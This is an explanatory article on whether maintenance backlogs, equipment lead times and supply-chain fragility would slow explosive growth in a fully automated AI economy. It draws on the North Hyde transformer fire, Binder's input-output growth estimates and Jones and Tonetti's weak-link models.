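# Physical maintenance and supply chain fragility as brakes on explosive AI-driven growth

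## What explosive growth means and what keeps an economy's machines running

Explosive growth, in the economics of artificial intelligence (AI), means growth in world output of about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate. Economists and AI researchers discuss it as a possible result of full automation, in which machines can do every task that production needs, including physical work and repair. A fully automated economy would have no shortage of workers, but it would still have to build factories, order machines from other factories, connect everything to a power grid and repair what breaks. Researchers disagree about how much this work would slow growth.

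### Growth rates and doubling times

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) puts growth in the United States at roughly 2% a year, a rate that has held steady for 150 years. World output grows at about 3%, partly because the population is growing and poorer countries are catching up. Growth has sped up greatly over longer periods. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that annual growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Another tenfold increase would bring it to 30%, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. However, the early figures are much less reliable than the recent ones, and the world economy has never grown at a rate close to 30%.

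Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define explosive growth as world output in a given year exceeding 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. The comparison with the earlier peak excludes recoveries. If a disaster cut world output by 40% and it then rose by 50% in a year, it would still be 10% below where it started.

Doubling times make these rates easier to picture. The doubling time in years is 0.69 divided by the continuous yearly growth rate, which is the rate when growth compounds at every moment instead of once a year. Continuous and once-a-year rates are nearly equal when growth is slow, but they differ widely when it is fast. For example, an economy growing at a continuous rate of 69% doubles in a year, which is a once-a-year rate of 100%.

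| Rise over one year | Continuous rate | Doubling time | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 3% | 3.0% | 23 years | 1.3 |
| 30% | 26% | 2.6 years | 14 |
| 100% | 69% | 1 year | 1,024 |

Authors also differ on what doubles. Erdil and Besiroglu mean inflation-adjusted output as statistical agencies measure it. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, counts physical output instead, arguing that full automation would make goods so cheap that today's prices would be a poor measure. Production of steel, machinery and electricity could double every year without measured world output doubling every year.

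The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which follows twelve indicators, reported no decisive evidence of explosive growth as of July 2026.

### Why machines that replace workers would speed growth up

In a workshop with ten lathes and ten machinists, an eleventh lathe adds little because nobody is free to run it. An economy can likewise add as many machines and buildings as it is willing to pay for, but its workforce grows only with the population. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a plain-language summary of Erdil and Besiroglu's paper, describes labour as probably the only key input that cannot readily grow in step with the economy. Rich countries therefore have little reason to invest much more than they do. Binder notes that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of what they reinvest replaces worn-out equipment.

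Robots and AI systems would remove that obstacle, since factories can make them. An economy could then invest its output in both machines and these new "workers", and use the extra output to pay for more of both. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reduce this mechanism to a formula in which growth equals the share of output that an economy reinvests, multiplied by what each unit of capital produces in a year, minus the rate at which capital wears out. Capital here is the stock of durable things used in production, such as machines, buildings, power lines and chips. Wear and repair affect growth through the last term. As an invented example, suppose 100 machines can build 50 more in a year, the owners put 40 of those to work and sell the rest to consumers, and 8 old machines wear out. The stock grows by 32%. If 16 wear out, it grows by 24%, which is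 below the explosive threshold.

New ideas could add a second loop. According to Davidson, for most of history more ideas brought more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. That loop broke around 1880, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose. AI systems that do research could restore it, and growth would then accelerate from year to year rather than stay at one high rate. In Trammell and Korinek's example, the robots double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second. Their review finds that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not. The case for explosive growth therefore depends heavily on machines making more machines.

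### One machine from order to retirement

A large power transformer is a good example. It changes the voltage of electricity so that power can travel long distances at high voltage and reach homes at low voltage. It consists mainly of an iron core and copper windings in a tank of insulating oil. Economists class it as a capital good, meaning a product that adds to or replaces capital.

Lead time is the time between ordering an item and having it in service. For transformers in the United States, the wait for delivery alone grew from months in 2020 to between two and four years in 2024, according to *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a report by NIAC, a federal advisory council.

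After that the machine may run for half a century. One transformer, at the North Hyde substation in west London, entered service in 1968 and caught fire on 20 March 2025, causing a power cut that closed Heathrow Airport. Because of the fire, the transformer has an unusually full public record. The *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025), by NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, traces its history. Maintenance is the inspection, servicing and repair that keep existing capital in service. The transformer's owner, National Grid Electricity Transmission, planned basic maintenance every four years and major maintenance every eleven, and in 2023 extended the intervals to five and fifteen years.

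Depreciation is the yearly loss of capital's value through wear, age and obsolescence. For an asset that lasts forty years, it averages 2.5% of the purchase price a year. A machine can be in much better condition overall than its age suggests, but worse in one part. Shortly before the fire, National Grid scored the North Hyde transformer at 12.7 on a scale where 100 marks the end of working life. The score left out the bushings, the insulated connections that carry current into the tank, because engineers can replace them. One of the bushings failed. In July 2018, staff had recorded enough moisture in an oil sample from it to require replacement under National Grid's own guidance, but nobody acted on the reading.

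The next basic service never happened. National Grid postponed it in October 2021 to work on riskier equipment, and again in October 2022 because of trouble with the neighbouring transformer. In September 2024 a defect at another substation meant that North Hyde had to stay switched on. The company then planned the work for May 2025 and moved it to November to suit its staff and resources. A service would have given engineers a chance to test the oil in the bushings, because they can take samples only while the transformer is off. But that test is a separate job, so the fire can't simply be blamed on the missed service. Switching a transformer off requires spare capacity elsewhere on the network, so maintenance is easy to postpone when capacity is short.

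Overdue maintenance work forms a backlog, which engineers and auditors usually express as an estimated cost. NESO instead counts machines, reporting that 108 of National Grid's 805 transformers, or 13%, were outside their normal maintenance cycle in May 2025. The company's policy allows up to 15%. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem (2026), has since asked National Grid for performance indicators on deferred maintenance and a plan to improve oil testing of bushings.

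When owners retire a machine, they have to join the order queue again for a new one. Replacement is new capital that takes the place of retired capital, and upkeep is maintenance plus replacement. A grid with 1,000 transformers that each last forty years needs an average of 25 new ones a year to stay the same size, and it grows only if factories supply more than that. Real fleets are harder to plan for, partly because their age is uncertain. The often-cited average age of 38 years for large American transformers comes from estimates from 2011 to 2014, and Reliamag's *The Aging Transformer Fleet* found no newer public census.

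### When one input can stand in for another

A baker who runs out of butter can use margarine, but no amount of butter can replace flour. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If butter becomes 10% more expensive relative to margarine and bakers cut the ratio of butter to margarine by 10%, the elasticity is one. It is above one if they cut the ratio by more, and below one if they cut it by less. When the elasticity is below one, every input is essential, and a limited supply of one input keeps output finite even if the others are unlimited. The scarce input is then called a bottleneck, or weak link.

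Trammell and Korinek put today's overall elasticity between machines and human workers at no more than one. Full automation would raise it, because machines could replace workers everywhere, but it would not necessarily raise the elasticity between machines and land or copper ore. If the elasticity between machines and some fixed resource stays below one, that resource eventually stops growth. If it equals one, the resource only slows growth, and perhaps not by much. In their model, long-run growth equals the rate of technical progress divided by the share of income that goes to inputs nobody can accumulate. That share is about two-thirds today, mostly wages, so progress of 1% a year supports long-run growth of about 1.5%. If land were the only such input left, with 5% of income, the same progress would support growth of 20%.

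### A delay, a lower rate and a ceiling

"Bottlenecks will slow it down" can mean that growth is delayed, that it is slower, or that output hits a ceiling. Suppose an economy produces 100 units in the year when full automation becomes possible, and could double its output every year after that. With a three-year delay, output stays flat for three years and then doubles yearly. With a lower growth rate, output starts growing at once but doubles only every two years. With a ceiling, output doubles yearly until it reaches a limit, say 500 units, and stays there.

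| | Start | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | 100 | 400 | 3,200 | 102,400 |
| Three-year delay | 100 | 100 | 400 | 12,800 |
| Lower rate | 100 | 200 | 566 | 3,200 |
| Ceiling | 100 | 400 | 500 | 500 |

In year five the three hampered economies are about the same size, so it is impossible to tell from that year's total alone which obstacle is at work. Five years later the delayed economy produces more than 25 times as much as the one under the ceiling.

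Binder concedes that businesses may need years to put new AI systems to use, but argues that this would delay the boom, not prevent it. Similarly, in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, a model of the transition posted on the forum LessWrong, the share of national output that investors initially divert into automated production affects when the first doubling comes but not the long-run growth rate. Consumption, however, lowers that rate. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months instead of roughly every 12.

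Lead times can delay the start of explosive growth if the wait is only for the first batch of robots. A wait that recurs with every new factory lowers the growth rate, because capital sits idle while the rest of the economy grows. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* gives the example of an economy that doubles every ten months, where capital tied up in a two-year construction project misses more than one doubling. Depreciation puts a ceiling on the stock of machines when extra machines add less and less output, as they do with a fixed workforce, because wear eventually absorbs all new investment. If machines can copy themselves without such diminishing returns, depreciation only lowers the growth rate by a few percentage points.

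### Capacity limits and fragility

The queue for transformers is a capacity limit, since factories cannot make as many as buyers want. Supply chain fragility is the tendency of a production network to lose much of its output when one supplier, route or part fails, and it can exist even where capacity is ample. The North Hyde substation, for example, had three transformers and needed only two. When one caught fire, the fire damaged the transformer next to it, which shut down 28 minutes later. The third was 30 metres away and unharmed, but it lost power because it was supplied through the same circuit as the second. More than 70,000 customers lost power. Heathrow had two other supply points, but its plan for rerouting power between them took 10 to 12 hours.

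Building more factories relieves a capacity limit but does little to reduce fragility if the new plants depend on the same supplier or cable. A single breakdown causes a delay, while frequent breakdowns lower the average growth rate. Jones connects fragility to weak links, since damage to one link can cause large losses when every link in a chain is essential.

Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about every year. This estimate is based on the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, expect the slowest essential tasks to limit growth long after machines have taken over most of the others. A third view is that maintenance is an underrated limit on growth, because a larger and faster-growing stock of machines needs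 more parts, repairs and downtime.

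## The case that an automated economy could double its physical output every year

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), uses ordinary industrial statistics to make the case for yearly doubling. Binder calculates how long American industry, if fully automated, would take to build a copy of itself, including its factories, power stations and machine tools. The calculation assumes no new technology beyond that automation.

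### From industrial accounts to a growth rate

An input-output table is an official account of what each industry buys from every other industry, such as how much electricity aluminium smelters buy and how much aluminium aircraft makers buy. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project American steel needs for 1950, missing by only a couple of percentage points. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* uses the American table for 2017 and divides the economy into 398 industries.

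The table covers only what industries use up in a year. An aircraft factory also needs buildings and tools that last for decades, so Binder adds figures for the capital each industry holds per dollar of yearly output. Private equipment and structures come to about $27 trillion, and roads, water systems and public power utilities raise the total to about $34 trillion. Binder then accounts for depreciation. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value a year and structures 2–4%, so part of each year's output only makes up for wear.

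The model then replaces the workers. Every industry buys computing, and industries with manual work also buy robots. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000. If it works around the clock at tasks worth $30 an hour, it produces about $260,000 of value a year and pays for itself in six weeks. A server, including its share of the data centre, costs about $425,000 and replaces about 130 workers. The figure of 130 relies on Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain.

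What remains is to find the von Neumann growth rate, which takes its name from the mathematician John von Neumann. In symbols, the economy has to satisfy

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x is the list of every industry's output. A holds the materials and services that each industry uses up per unit of output, D the replacement of worn-out capital, and B the capital each industry needs per unit of yearly output. The growth rate is g. The equation states that everything produced goes into current production, replacement or expansion, with nothing left for consumers. For an economy whose industries all depend on one another, only one value of g allows every industry to grow in step, and it comes with one particular mix of industries.

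### An example with machines and energy

A hypothetical economy has a single kind of machine, which can work in a workshop or a power station. In a workshop it makes one new machine a year and uses 100 units of energy. In a power station it generates 200 units a year. One machine in ten wears out every year.

Two workshop machines use exactly as much energy as one power-station machine supplies. The best use of 300 machines is therefore to put 200 in workshops and 100 in power stations. The workshops make 200 new machines a year, 30 old ones wear out, and the stock grows by 170, or 57%. Any other split leaves something idle:

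| In workshops | In power stations | New machines a year | Net growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50 | 100 | 23% |
| 200 | 100 | 200 | 57% |
| 150 | 150 | 150 | 40% |

With 250 machines in workshops, there is only enough energy for 100 new machines, and with 150 in workshops, half the energy is wasted. If new machines start work as soon as they are finished, the economy grows continuously at a rate of 0.57 a year and doubles in 1.2 years.

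Trammell and Korinek's formula gives the same rate. Making one machine a year takes one machine in a workshop and half a machine in a power station, so capital per unit of output is 1.5. Dividing 1 by 1.5 gives 0.67, and subtracting 0.10 for wear gives 0.57. A higher ratio of capital to output slows growth. Suppose every ten machines need a robot operator that takes as many resources to build and run as a machine. The 300 machines then need 30 robots, and growth falls to 0.51. Running the workshops and power stations at night speeds growth up, because the same machines produce more.

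### The results for American industry

Binder's results also depend heavily on how intensively plants run. The table below gives continuous annual growth rates, and each row adds a complication to the one above.

| | Today's operating hours | Emergency utilisation | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing at a cost | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and fuel twice as capital-intensive | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
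| Building lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Part of output consumed | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The emergency utilisation figure comes from a Census Bureau survey that asks manufacturers how much they could produce in a national emergency, with crews working day and night. It allows realistic downtime for servicing machines, changing tools and letting equipment cool. At that level, after accounting for construction lags and costlier mining, the economy grows at 0.59 a year and doubles in 1.2 years. In the last column, every plant runs every hour of the week without downtime, so the economy grows at 0.95 a year and doubles in about nine months.

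Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the two, since robots could service machines faster than human crews. The industrial accounts contain no evidence for this assumption about maintenance. When Binder also modeled machines wearing out faster under harder use, the rates fell somewhat.

The result is not specific to the United States. Coarser tables for 18 rich countries, assuming free labour and normal operating hours, give an average growth rate of 0.54 once Binder excludes Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data are unreliable. Germany is slowest at 0.39, a doubling time of 1.8 years.

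The cost of replacing workers matters more than Binder sometimes suggests. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder says even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth. Yet in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the same increase lowers growth at emergency utilisation from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from under 11 months to 18. The plausible range for Carlsmith's estimate also spans a factor of 10,000. Binder, posting on LessWrong as djbinder, concedes that computing at a thousand times the assumed cost could be a strong drag, but expects falling prices to remove it before long.

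### Ore, oil and the switch to electricity

Mining becomes more expensive as it moves to poorer deposits. Copper ore contained about 2% metal in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today, so miners have to dig up four times as much rock per tonne of copper. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so a second copy of the world's capital would take as much copper again as people have ever mined. Binder estimates that copper mines would then need 1.4 times as much capital per tonne, and 3.3 times as much in an economy ten times today's size. Mining is such a small part of the economy that costlier metals would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. Aluminium could also replace copper in most electrical uses, though it would take up more space.

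Oil is a bigger problem. Producers have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels so far and could recover roughly 1,500 billion more. Doubling the world's capital would use 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and a fivefold increase, which would take less than three years at one doubling every 1.2 years, would require more oil than producers could recover. Gas and coal would last much longer, but burning them on that scale would do enormous damage to the climate.

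The alternative is to run everything on electricity from other sources, which ties up more capital. In the two-sector example, if a power-station machine generated 100 units of energy instead of 200, half of all machines would have to make energy and growth would fall from 0.57 to 0.40. Growth falls similarly in Binder's full model at emergency utilisation and projected 2030 costs, from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power and to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Those rates leave out building lags, and four hours of storage is not enough to last a night.

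Binder doubled mining and fuel costs in the main results partly to cover the switch to renewable power, but these separate estimates are considerably lower. The headline figure of 0.59 is therefore optimistic for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. Binder accepts that, at today's production costs, such an economy would take closer to two years than one to double.

### Why building time costs more when growth is fast

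If every machine takes six months to build, the machines entering service today were started six months ago, when the economy was smaller. An economy growing at 3% a year was only about 1.5% smaller then, but one that doubles every year was 29% smaller. Its batch of new machines is therefore 29% smaller than it would be if machines took no time to build.

*The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* captures this in a model with one industry and no depreciation:

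g = r × e^(−g × lag)

Here r is the growth rate without a lag and g is the actual rate. Because g appears on both sides, one has to solve the equation by trial and error. With a half-year lag it gives:

| Rate without a lag | Rate with a half-year lag | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 18% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 30% |
| 2 | 1.13 | 43% |
| 4 | 1.71 | 57% |

Making machines twice as productive therefore helps less and less as growth speeds up, and eventually building time sets the pace almost alone.

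At the construction speeds assumed in the main results, the loss of growth is moderate. Binder takes the average lag to be half the construction time, because materials reach a building site gradually and the last of them arrive shortly before completion. The headline figures use a lag of six months for structures and one month for equipment. A six-month lag corresponds to a project of about a year, which is plausible, since most factories take one to two years to build and Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. Even a two-year lag on structures, which would mean four-year projects, lowers growth at emergency utilisation only from 0.79 to 0.49 if equipment has no lag, and the economy would still double every 17 months. This is one of the stronger parts of the case, because construction would have to be very slow to prevent explosive growth on its own.

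However, the lags leave out the time buyers spend in a queue. Part 3 of the series allows three months for a power transformer, which is how long a factory needs to make one, although American buyers have been waiting years. Binder argues that long lead times reflect the length of the queue rather than the difficulty of the work. If transformer factories grew in step with the rest of the economy, there need not be a queue. They are not keeping pace today, and a queue could hold back the first few years of growth even if it later disappeared.

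### What happens when people consume some of the output

A growth rate with no consumption is a limit, not a forecast. To estimate how much people would reinvest, Binder uses a standard formula named after the economist Frank Ramsey:

growth = (von Neumann rate − discount rate) ÷ elasticity of marginal utility

The discount rate is how much less people care about consumption simply because it comes later. The elasticity of marginal utility measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With a discount rate of zero, an elasticity of 1 means reinvesting everything and an elasticity of 2 means reinvesting half. In a survey Binder cites, more than 200 economists gave an average elasticity of 1.35, which would mean reinvesting about three-quarters. Binder's illustration gives growth rates of 0.32 a year at emergency utilisation and 0.57 at 168 hours a week, or doubling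 times of 2.2 and 1.2 years. With today's operating hours the rate is 0.23, which compounds to 26% a year, just under the threshold for explosive growth.

Binder thinks competition would push reinvestment higher than the formula suggests. Suppose two countries start out equal and could both grow at 0.80 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the output of the second after two years.

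Together, though, the deductions would slow growth considerably. An economy running on solar or nuclear power at 2030 costs would grow at a rate of 0.45 to 0.50. Building lags would lower that to about 0.4 if they reduced it by the same proportion as in the main results, and consuming half of the output would lower it further to about 0.2. That is 22% a year, around seven times the recent rate of world growth but not explosive. To stay above 30%, such an economy would have to reinvest well over half of its output or find better ways of producing things.

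### Getting there from today's economy

All these rates describe an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth, and today's mix is far from that. Machinery would rise from 1.1% of American output to 17% in the fastest-growing economy, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. Much of what Americans have built, such as homes, shops and offices, is of little use for making more machines.

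To estimate how long the change would take, Binder models it with a simpler table of 71 industries. In the model, a planner decides where new capital goes at every moment and never lets consumption fall below today's level. Whether the planner ultimately wants more electricity or more shoes, the quickest way to get there over a long enough horizon is to build up the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to the final goal near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long trip similarly heads for the motorway whatever the destination.

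Output of machinery and metals could double within months, because the economy produces so little of them now compared with what it would need. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the essential industries to grow, because they are already large and power stations take a lot of capital. Binder treats utility output as the best single measure of the economy's size, since every other industry needs energy.

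In the model's most favourable case, with plants running at emergency levels, all output reinvested and no building lags, utilities take 2.4 years to double. Plausible lags and investment rates stretch this to about four or five years. With a half-year lag and half of output invested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3 more, because the right factories exist by then. With a one-year lag and 30% of output invested, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Investing more than about 70% of output doesn't speed up growth, because makers of machinery and other capital goods can't expand any faster. Tearing down unneeded shops and offices for their materials would save a few months at most.

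The transition is mostly a delay, and any time businesses take to adopt AI would add to it. However, industry might already have shifted towards robots and machinery by the time full automation is possible, which would shorten the delay.

### Faster methods of production

Companies chose the methods in the 2017 table for a world where labour is expensive and people have to be present. Part 3 of the series estimates how much faster the economy could grow if it switched to other methods that exist now or existed in the past.

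The simplest saving for an automated company is to remove everything that is there only for people, such as desks, car parks and the payroll department. This raises growth at emergency utilisation from 0.68 to 0.88. Both rates include lags, which Binder estimated for each industry using the fastest times anyone has achieved. Better management adds a little more growth. A factory at the 90th percentile of its industry gets roughly 50% more output from its inputs than an average one, and Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of that gap.

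Labour from robots and computers would also cost only about 8% of today's wages, so it would be cheaper to use more labour and less equipment. Binder adds a saving from using cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Together, the four changes bring growth to between 1.28 and 1.41 a year. The upper figure relies on limits for each type of equipment that the AI model Claude estimated without measurements.

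Older production methods, recorded in past input-output tables, may also save equipment. The von Neumann growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947 because industry has spent seventy years replacing workers with machines. When wages are high, a steel mill with five workers and elaborate equipment outcompetes one with fifty workers and simple equipment, but the simpler mill is the better choice when robots are cheap and capital is scarce. Binder's model can use methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for the 97 products that are similar enough to compare. With only the most comparable products, and without offices, growth is 1.12 a year. With all 97 products and most of the other savings, it reaches 1.69 to 1.84.

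Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The lower end is better supported because it depends only on the closest comparisons between old and new products and on removing things that exist for human workers. The whole range leaves out consumption, and Binder has not recalculated how quickly the older methods would use up resources.

*The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 4* identifies energy as the tightest limit. It calculates how long the capital in each industry takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers need. This payback time is 1.6 years for solar electricity but less than a month for machine tools or steel. Even without offices, an economy that runs on today's solar technology grows at a rate of only 0.48 per year. Binder also sketches a solar power system that would take decades of engineering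 progress, with thin panels that last a single year, and finds that the economy could then double in a few weeks if energy were the only limit. It is unclear whether the rest of the economy could keep up. Binder names vehicles, robots and chips as possible obstacles because their supply chains are long and complex.

### A similar answer from robots

Other researchers who assume full automation estimate similar speeds. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar start from robots instead of industrial accounts. They argue that once AI can do all the thinking and robots can do the manual work, robot factories using today's physical technology could copy themselves about once a year. They expect later doublings to be faster as the technology improves.

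The number of robots could, for a time, double faster than the whole economy. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, making robots is only 1.4% of output, so robot makers could double the number of robots several times within a year or two by taking steel, motors and electronics from other buyers. To keep doubling it every year after that, they would also need the number of mines, power stations and machine tools to double each year. Binder's tables include those suppliers, so they support the idea that a one-year robot doubling time could last. They aren't evidence that robots will be able to do the work, which both estimates assume.

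### Four assumptions

Full automation is the most important assumption, as Binder acknowledges. Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen. Binder also argues that automation need not be complete, because growth at this speed requires machines that can mine, build and assemble, but not ones that can babysit or sing. If people still had to do one task in twenty, everyone released from the other nineteen could move to it, and Binder calculates that production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years. The argument works only if the freed workers can learn the remaining task and get to where it needs doing, and if AI has taken over that task by the time the extra workers run out.

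The assumption that production methods stay as they were in 2017 matters less. Binder considers it conservative, and Part 3 supports this, since every change of method examined there speeds up growth. But the assumption is too generous in one respect, because it lets industry keep burning oil that it would soon exhaust.

A table with 398 industries is detailed by the standards of economics, but a single line can contain thousands of products. The capital figures are less detailed. They cover only about 70 groups of industries, and Binder gives every industry in a group the same amount of capital per dollar of output. If only one company can make a part, the table shows only its sales, combined with those of other companies in its industry. Averaging doesn't always raise the estimated growth rate, since a table with 45 industries gives a lower rate for the United States than the one with 398.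 But that comparison can't reveal a product whose supply can't grow however much buyers spend. When a LessWrong reader suggested chips as an example, djbinder answered that they are a small share of the capital required and that the industry could make up for long lead times by building more capacity, but acknowledged that a larger sector might hide a bottleneck.

The growth rate's last assumption is that each industry expands in exactly the right proportion, which a planner with perfect foresight arranges in the transition model. In the example with 300 machines, putting 50 too many in workshops cut growth from 57% to 23%. Real investors would make such mistakes and discover them only after building the factories. Binder expects them to bid up the prices of machinery and construction, which would draw idle plants back into use and direct money to whatever is scarce. Prices would correct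 many errors, but each correction would take at least as long as building the missing plant.

### Possible or likely

Vasco Grilo raised a broader objection on the Effective Altruism Forum when he reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder by Moorhouse (2026). Grilo liked the work but thought that it shows only that an industrial explosion is possible and provides very little information about how likely it is. This is a fair description of the calculation itself, which gives the fastest growth rate that a set of production methods allows. An input-output table does not show whether governments would permit the mines and power lines, or whether owners would reinvest their profits.

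Binder argues that rivalry makes the build-up likely. A state that restricted robots would lose factories to neighboring states, and a country that gave them up would fall behind one that did not. In Binder's view, regulation would slow the build-up, but stopping it would require agreement among all countries that could obtain robots and AI, and each could become far richer within a few years by breaking that agreement. This argument about incentives is reasonable, but it is not backed by data, as the growth rates are. It also explains why someone would want to build at full speed better than it explains how they would get every part on time.

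## The case that the slowest essential task sets the pace

Economists who expect AI to speed up growth only gradually usually argue that production is constrained by its weak links. Production requires many different tasks, and doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another. Machines improve quickly at the tasks they perform, but people perform the rest and improve slowly. The slow tasks therefore limit total output, however productive the fast ones become.

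Jones uses computing as an example. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to compute. In lecture slides, Jones uses more physical examples, including the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, supply chains during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the ASML machines that chip makers depend on.

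### The constant-elasticity formula

Suppose production takes two equally important tasks, in quantities a and b. Economists usually combine them like this:

Y = (½a^ρ + ½b^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula for output simplifies to Y = 2 ÷ (1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the amounts of the two tasks. If both tasks start at 1, so does output. Increasing a to 10 while b stays at 1 raises output to 2 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.8. As a grows without limit, 1/a approaches zero and output approaches 2.

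The result depends heavily on the elasticity:

| Elasticity | Output if one task rises tenfold | Output if it rises without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit |

In this formula, output can never exceed twice b when the elasticity is 0.5. So if b grows by 3% a year, output eventually grows by 3% a year too, even if a doubles every month. But output can double every year if b does.

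Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3. The estimates they cite of how easily machines replace workers range from 0.3 to 0.7, and most estimates are below one. They also point to computers, whose share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% while computing power soared. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share on it as it became cheaper. This is good evidence about the past, but it comes from an economy in which machines could not do most human work.

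To illustrate the weak-link argument, Jones and Tonetti imagine that AI becomes infinitely productive at cognitive work that now earns a third of national income. Output rises by less than a fifth if the elasticity of substitution is 0.3, by half if it is 0.5, and to more than triple its original level if it is 0.75. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so making it infinitely productive would add only about 2% to output at an elasticity of 0.5.

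These calculations hold the rest of the economy fixed, so the accountants and programmers whom AI replaces do not take other jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu instead let people and equipment move to tasks that machines can't yet do. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and machines do nine-tenths of all tasks without limit. Output rises tenfold if nobody moves, and a hundredfold if everyone moves to the remaining tenth. The real gain would probably lie between the two figures, because an accountant needs time to retrain as an electrician. Binder's argument that growth could continue for years while people still do one task in twenty relies on the same kind of movement.

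### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti also try to measure how much automation contributed to past growth. There are no official statistics on which tasks machines have taken over, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. It listed at least 100 essential tasks for each industry, all of which people could in principle do, and then estimated how far machines had taken over each in different years. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In an average year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

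Jones and Tonetti combine these estimates with official productivity data and find that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. They estimate that if no more tasks had passed to machines after 1950, but machines and people had kept improving at their actual rates, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Productivity growth here means the growth in output that extra workers and equipment don't explain. Machines would have kept improving at the same third of tasks while the other two-thirds held output back.

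The 87% figure is much less certain than it looks. With an elasticity of 0.1 it falls to 57%, and with 0.5 it rises to 134%, which would mean that productivity had shrunk. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the measured advantage of machines almost disappears and the method gives no usable figure. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called their reliance on ChatGPT the key weak link in the results. The calculation also assumes that inventors would have kept improving the same machines at the same speed even if those machines could not take on new work.

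Even so, much of past growth plausibly came from giving machines new tasks, which would support optimists as well as pessimists. If growth depends on how quickly machines take over weak links, AI that takes them over faster should speed up growth.

### Two simulations of the future

For their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Output pays for research, research produces ideas, and ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks and raise output again. Workers in these simulations move to the tasks that machines have not taken over.

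In one simulation, machines keep improving as they have across American business, and growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be without the acceleration. In the other, machines everywhere improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, which is impossible, so the model stops being meaningful at that point.

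Growth explodes only if machines can eventually do every essential task, or all but a vanishing share of them. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. Output keeps rising, but permanently at this slower rate.

In the slower simulation, however, whether machines will eventually do everything makes almost no difference for 75 years. Binder therefore goes too far in claiming that economists who predict slow growth are really predicting that full automation will never happen, since they may just expect it to come late.

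Both forecasts depend on calibration, the choice of numbers that make a model fit past data. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for the strength of the feedback loop:

strength ≈ (human improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ initial growth

In the slower simulation the strength is (0.5 + 1.7 ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3, or about 1. In the faster one, where the automation rate is 4%, it is about 2. Growth explodes if the strength is above 1 and settles at a steady rate if it is below 1, but small differences in strength change that rate greatly when the strength is close to 1. Jones and Tonetti's more exact figure for the slower simulation is 0.95, which implies that growth would very gradually approach 19% a year. A strength of 0.90 would give 9%, and 0.98 would give 49%. Their data on past automation are not nearly precise enough to distinguish between these values.

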